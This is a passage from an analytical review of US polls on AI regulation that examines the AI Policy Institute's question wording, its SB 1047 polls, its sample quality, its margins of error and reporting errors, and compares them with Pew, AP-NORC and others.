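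Independent surveys come close to AIPI's results on how much regulation people want. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59% favored strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% favored minimal regulation to promote innovation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center offered a middle option, and 68% still said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 22% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said too much. Among Democrats, 80% said too little, as did 58% of Republicans. In the center's earlier survey, covered in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), even 43% of those who expected AI to be very good for the country wanted the government to do more.

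Views are less settled on which level of government should regulate AI. In Annenberg's February–March survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states and 33% were not sure. When AIPI offered a compromise that let states regulate until Congress passed a law, 50% chose it and only 14% were unsure. The compromise was a sensible-sounding choice for people without a firm view, so the 50% probably includes many who had not thought about federal and state powers before.

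People can want the government to regulate AI without expecting it to do the job well. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

| Poll | Whom people distrust, and with what | Share with little or no trust |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 2023 | Technology executives, to regulate AI | 82% |
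| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | 74% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | The US government, to regulate AI effectively | 67% |
| Fox News, January 2026 | The federal government, to regulate AI properly | 63% |

The three figures on industry come from different questions. AIPI asked whether executives could be trusted to regulate a technology they profit from, and a person can like a company's products while doubting that it will police itself. Pew asked about companies in general, including many that only use AI. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because Gallup (2026) also asked about businesses' use of AI and found that only 27% trusted them a lot or some. The answer options may account for the rest of the difference. Most Americans distrust the industry on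 all three measures, but AIPI's 82% applies only to self-regulation and dates from 2023.

Distrust of the government depends partly on who is in office. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. In AP-NORC's October poll, 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. AIPI asked instead what the government should do, and 67% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans chose government-led standards, a gap of only six points.

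Low confidence could still weaken support once a real agency started making decisions. AIPI mentioned too much government control as an objection to some proposals, but it never asked whether voters expected the rules to work. If they don't, its 62% measures a preference for government over companies more than faith in regulation. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), quoting a Reuters/Ipsos poll, suggests that many voters hold both views, since most want new regulations and also think that neither the administration nor Congress takes the risks seriously enough.

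### Agreement when nobody objects

The highest figures in AIPI's June survey come from three agree/disagree items. Respondents agreed by 86% to 6% that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. They agreed by 84% to 7% that Congress should address the risk of losing control, and by 82% to 8% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. AIPI gave no counterargument to any of these items. Support was lower, from 55% to 71%, for the eight proposals it presented with arguments from both supporters and critics.

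Acquiescence, or agreeing out of habit, probably explains part of that gap. Pollsters can detect it by mixing opposing statements. YouGov included both supportive and critical statements about AI in its poll of late May 2026. All three of AIPI's statements favoured control, so a respondent who agreed out of habit would look like a committed supporter of AI safety.

But the questions differ in subject as well as format. An off switch sounds free, and AIPI did not say how it would work or what it would cost. Comparing the statement on smarter-than-human AI with the temporary ban is more informative, because both would hold back more powerful systems until developers or researchers could show that they were safe. Support was 82% for the statement alone, 63% for the ban when the alternative was no regulation, and 21% for the ban when the alternative was guardrails. The fall is not purely an effect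 of format, because the statement concerns future systems and the ban would take effect at once. Still, the same respondents gave all these answers within two days, and the 82% clearly does not measure support for a law.

Academic pollsters get equally lopsided results from similar questions. Rutgers University asked about several requirements, including one for schools to disclose when AI evaluates students, and fewer than 6% disagreed with any of them. AIPI's finding that 6% oppose an off switch is therefore normal for an attractive statement with no stated drawback.

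The AP-NORC poll provides a better check on whether people care about control. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. A gap of some 30 points is hard to attribute to a habit of approving every worthy aim. However, protecting workers scored about as high as control, so control does not stand out as the public's top priority.

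In the University of Maryland's 2025 survey, people readily accepted arguments on both sides, though this may have done little to change their conclusion. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* presented five arguments for its proposed government test and five against. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, and smaller majorities said the same of each opposing one. For the first pair, the shares were 83% and 60%, so at least 43% found both arguments convincing. That is not necessarily a contradiction, since both may have merit, but a pollster who presented only one could collect a lot of agreement with it.

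The survey had no "not sure" option, which probably raised the final share in favour of the test, 79%. On a scale from 0 to 10, 70% rated the proposal above the midpoint and 15% called it "just tolerable", so the 79% seems to include some people who only tolerate it. The 70% is almost the same as the 71% who backed mandatory safety tests in AIPI's June survey.

Acquiescence probably doesn't explain the Maryland majority. Survey researchers have generally found it more common among people with less education, but support for the tests rose with education, from 75% among those with a high-school education or less to 93% among those with postgraduate degrees. However, the proposal covered AI used in loans, hiring, health care and similar decisions, and the tests would look for bias, legal violations and weak data protection. The result supports AIPI's claim that most Americans want the government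 to check AI before release, but it doesn't show how many would want checks for the catastrophic risks AIPI was founded to address.

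## Tests of AIPI's wording, samples and reporting

Support for bans and regulators varied considerably with the alternative offered, but the policies in those comparisons usually differed too. California's SB 1047 is a better test of wording because, between May and September 2024, pollsters with opposing interests described the same bill to Californians in very different ways.

### Six polls on SB 1047

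The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill, commissioned the first poll. In David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), 77% supported a proposal to make companies test their most powerful AI systems before release. If the tests showed a system could shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". Respondents heard no argument against the proposal.

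AIPI's July poll, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), described the bill's safety tests and liability rules and then gave both sides' arguments. Supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Opponents warned of red tape, companies leaving California and harm to small and open-source developers, and accused supporters of fear mongering. Respondents supported the bill by 59% to 20%. AIPI reported 65% support and 25% opposition in *Poll*, its release on an early August survey. The American Prospect reported 70% support in a late August survey but gave no opposition figure. It quoted the opening of the survey question, which matches the opening of the July question.

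The California Chamber of Commerce hired Bold Decision to run its own poll. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) shows that respondents first read that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would create a new agency and could cost small startups tens of millions of dollars in fines if they failed to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". The question did not mention safety tests or give any argument for the bill, and 28% of respondents supported it while 46% opposed it. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came from the bill's language on penalties. But the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, which rules out almost any small startup.

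AIPI ran its September poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill who was then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Their full question, which AIPI published, listed the bill's safety protocols, audits, state board and civil lawsuits, then gave the opponents' case that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry and harm open-source AI. The supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons came last. The result was 62% to 25%.

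| Poll | Dates, 2024 | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, for a co-sponsor | May 18–22 | For only | 77% | Not reported | Unknown |
| AIPI | July 9 | Both sides | 59% | 20% | +39 |
| AIPI | August 4–5 | Not quoted in the release | 65% | 25% | +40 |
| Bold Decision, for the Chamber | August 9–12 | Against only | 28% | 46% | -18 |
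| AIPI | Late August | Both sides | 70% | Not reported | Unknown |
| AIPI and Dean Ball | September 13–14 | Both sides | 62% | 25% | +37 |

AIPI's early August poll and the Chamber's poll are the best pair to compare because they were only four days apart. Net support differed by 58 points. The Chamber offered "neutral" as an answer, which may have led some weak supporters to choose it, but that can't explain why 46% of its respondents were opposed. Nearly all of the gap must come from what each pollster told people about the bill.

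Most Californians evidently had no firm view of SB 1047. The two results still don't deserve equal weight, because the Chamber asked respondents about a bill that punished small startups, which SB 1047 did not do. The co-sponsor's description was closer to the text but just as one-sided. A Democratic strategist told The American Prospect it was surprising that only 46% of respondents opposed the bill when asked the Chamber's question.

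Net support for the bill was 37 points with Ball's wording, only slightly below the 39 or 40 without it. This is the best evidence that AIPI's own questions on the bill were reasonably fair, but it isn't conclusive, because other things changed too. Lawmakers amended the bill to meet many of the AI company Anthropic's objections, Elon Musk endorsed it and Nancy Pelosi opposed it. AIPI also went from polling "California respondents" in July to likely voters in September. Any of these changes could have hidden a modest effect of wording. The share with no opinion also fell, from 22% in July to about 13% in September, and support among those with an opinion fell from 75% to 71%.

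A critic's approval also doesn't guarantee that a question contains the arguments most likely to persuade voters. Specialists care a great deal about the future of open-source AI, but more people probably worry about lost jobs. The question also gave the bill's official name, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which may have raised support. The only public account of how Ball and AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, agreed on the wording seems to come from AIPI.

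Support was lower on later questions in the same poll. On the first question, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. After more arguments, 54% agreed with its supporters and 28% with its opponents. When the question named prominent people and groups on each side, the result was 48% to 33%, so the lead fell from 37 points to 15. Between the first question and the last, support fell from 68% to 50% among Democrats but only from 53% to 47% among Republicans. The names probably explain much of this difference, since Musk was among the supporters and two well-known Democrats, Pelosi and San Francisco mayor London Breed, were among the opponents. The last question also repeated arguments and asked which side people agreed with, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the names. But voters in a real campaign would hear plenty of endorsements, so 48% to 33% may be a better guide to a referendum than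 62% to 25%.

AIPI's July poll gives a similar reason for caution. Although 59% supported the bill, only 47% wanted their state legislators to vote for it, and 38% were not sure.

### The eight framings of 2026

AIPI wrote all eight framings of federal oversight in its June 2026 report. Net support ranged from 36 to 70 points, a spread of 34. Results varied more in the SB 1047 polls, where the Chamber's wording produced a result 58 points below AIPI's within a week.

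The eight framings are also a weaker experiment than AIPI implies. AIPI mentions "split-sample experiments" in its methodology, in which a pollster randomly divides respondents and gives each group a different wording. But all 1,007 respondents apparently answered all eight questions. AIPI's topline shows a smaller base for questions that only some people answered, such as the 823 asked about their 2024 vote, but not for any of the eight. People who had just backed safety testing would probably have tried to stay consistent when a similar question followed. The eight also describe different policies, so even a split sample would not have isolated the effect of wording.

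The order of the questions may also have affected the results. The lowest figure, 59%, came from the survey's first question about AI, which asked about government testing for national security risks. The two highest, 78% and 71%, came from the last two of the eight questions, after respondents had read several times about bioweapons and cyberattacks and had considered a statement about losing control of AI. The content of the questions explains part of the difference, since the 78% chose guardrails over no regulation at all.

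The 59% to 23% result is therefore the safest of the eight to quote. Respondents answered the question before other AI questions could prime them, and it includes the critics' case, though it also mentions bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Net support was 36 points, almost the same as in the poll with Ball, although the policies and populations differ. AIPI acknowledges in the web version of its report that the size of the majority depends on the question.

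### Who answers AIPI's polls

AIPI's main evidence for its samples is a comparison with YouGov. AIPI wrote in its June 2026 report that it had paid YouGov in 2023 to repeat a set of its questions with the same wording and target population, and that the results "tracked closely". It doesn't name the questions or give the sample sizes, and it doesn't appear to have published the two sets of figures. YouGov also ran AIPI's surveys in July and September 2023, and AIPI reported the September survey in *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* (2023). Those surveys can't replace the missing comparison because AIPI has released no parallel results from its own panels.

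Even a close match would leave some doubt, because YouGov also uses an opt-in panel and the two could share the same errors. The comparison is also three years old, and AI has since made it much easier to fake survey responses in bulk.

AIPI and Pew Research Center both asked about concern more recently, in June 2026. Their overall figures were close, at 56% and 52%, but their results by age look very different.

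| AIPI age group | Concerned | Excited | Pew age group | Concerned | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 41% | 26% | 18–29 | 55% | 11% |
| 35–49 | 50% | 17% | 30–49 | 51% | 12% |
| 50–64 | 53% | 24% | 50–64 | 47% | 8% |
| 65 and over | 73% | 12% | 65 and over | 59% | 4% |

The gap between the youngest and oldest groups is 32 points in AIPI's poll and 4 in Pew's. Pew's middle option explains only some of the difference between the polls, because among people who took a side the gap is still about 25 points in AIPI's poll and 10 in Pew's.

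The mismatch in age bands can't account for much of the gap, because AIPI's youngest group includes people aged 30 to 34, and Pew found 51% concern among those aged 30 to 49, well above AIPI's 41%. The restriction to likely voters could matter more. Young people who vote are probably better educated than those who don't, and AI Impacts found that college-educated respondents tend to be somewhat less concerned about AI.

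Opt-in error is also a plausible cause. Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's methods chief, explains in a Pew *Q&A* that opt-in polls often match probability polls for adults as a whole but have produced erroneous data for young adults. She adds that bogus respondents tend to give positive answers such as "yes". Yes-saying alone doesn't fit AIPI's results well, because only 74% of its youngest group agreed with the off-switch statement, compared with 86% overall. Careless, random answering fits better, because it would lower that agreement and make concern and excitement look more evenly balanced.

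However, opt-in polls don't always show a large age gap. In YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence AI affect economy negatively than positively* (2026), 28% of adults under 45 thought AI was moving at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults. This is only a rough check because the question was about pace, but it suggests that something more specific to AIPI's sample or question contributed to AIPI's age gap.

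The age pattern, which AIPI's report calls the study's widest demographic split, is probably the report's least reliable finding. AIPI found less concern than Pew among the youngest respondents, so the pattern doesn't suggest that AIPI inflated its overall result. But it found more concern than Pew among the old. The two polls' overall figures match closely partly by chance, because these differences offset each other.

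AIPI gives its June 2026 survey of 1,007 people a margin of error of ±4.2 points. For a result near 50%, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or 0.98/√n, where n is the size of a simple random sample. The survey is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of (0.98/0.042)², or about 540, people. Without weighting, the margin would have been ±3.1 points, so AIPI has apparently allowed for the precision it lost by counting some respondents more heavily than others.

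That loss is fairly normal. The Annenberg Public Policy Center publishes its design effect, the factor by which weighting and similar adjustments shrink the effective sample. In summer 2026 it was 1.67, which reduced 1,320 interviews to the equivalent of about 790. AIPI's margin implies a factor of about 1.85. The loss was much larger in AIPI's July 2024 California poll, where a margin of ±5.2 on 1,000 people implies an effective sample of only about 355. The Chamber's margin of ±3.09 comes from applying the formula to all 1,005 respondents, with no allowance for weighting.

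Results for subgroups are much less certain. AIPI says its smallest groups, such as single age bands, contain roughly 200 to 400 people. If weighting reduces precision as much for these groups as for the whole sample, their margins of error are about ±7 to ±9 points. Chance could explain some of the 14-point difference from Pew among young people, but probably not all of it.

A margin of error does not account for a slanted question, an unusual pool of volunteers or a mistake in the press release. For an opt-in poll, the margin also assumes that weighting has made the volunteers resemble a random sample. The AIPI and Chamber polls of August 2024 had margins of ±4.9 and ±3.09 points, yet their figures for support for the bill differed by 37 points. AIPI did not list age among its weights for the July and September 2024 polls, though it did in 2026. The omission was a real weakness because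 age may matter a great deal on this subject.

### What AIPI reports and what it leaves out

AIPI's launch release gives two figures for accidental catastrophe, 83% and 86%. AI Impacts' list of the answers supports 86%, the sum of the 28% who called a catastrophe extremely likely, the 25% who called it very likely and the 33% who called it somewhat likely. The Washington Examiner also reported 86% at the time. No combination of the listed answers produces 83%, so that figure is probably a mistake. AIPI still had both figures online in July 2026.

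A bigger problem with the question is that AIPI seems to have offered three options for people who thought a catastrophe likely and only one for those who didn't. AI Impacts lists "extremely likely", "very likely", "somewhat likely" and "not at all", which 7% chose. Those four shares leave only another 7% of respondents for any other answer. People who thought a catastrophe unlikely but conceivable would have had to choose "somewhat likely". Just 53% called it very or extremely likely.

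The same problem affects AIPI's figure of 76% for voters who believed AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. AI Impacts lists the answers as levels of concern, with 24% extremely concerned, 19% very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned, which add up to 76%. AIPI therefore probably misdescribed a measure of concern as a belief about what is possible. The figure should be compared with the 46% of YouGov respondents who were concerned about AI ending the human race in spring 2023. AIPI's lopsided answer scale could explain much of that 30-point gap.

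The 82% on AIPI's homepage is a real poll result, but the homepage loosely describes it as support for a slowdown. Those respondents chose to go "slowly and deliberately", an answer that someone content with the current pace could easily give.

In November 2026, AIPI's homepage still showed five undated results from July 2023. One was that 54% believed human-level AI would arrive within five years. Respondents meant by mid-2028, but a visitor in November 2026 would take it to mean late 2031. The homepage also gave concern as 62% to 21%, although AIPI's June 2026 survey had found 56% to 18%.

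The June 2026 report contains two errors that make voters look more united than they were. According to a chart heading, every oversight measure tested has more than 65% support among Republicans, but in the topline, 62% of Republicans chose required review, 61% chose government-led standards and 49% supported shared international standards. The report also calls the 11-point difference on export controls the widest partisan gap in the study, but the gap was 17 points on the choice between a temporary ban and no regulation. Most of the measures still had majority support among Republicans.

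Anyone can find such errors because AIPI publishes its full question wording and crosstabs, which break the answers down by group. It did so for the June 2026 survey and for its first SB 1047 poll, in *AIPI SB1047 California Poll Croostabs* (2024). The Chamber, by contrast, promoted its result in a Politico newsletter before it posted the full poll. AIPI is less open about its samples. Its June 2026 report doesn't say how many respondents failed the attention checks or how much less their answers counted, and the only account of the YouGov comparison, which could answer some of the doubts about its panels, is a single sentence.
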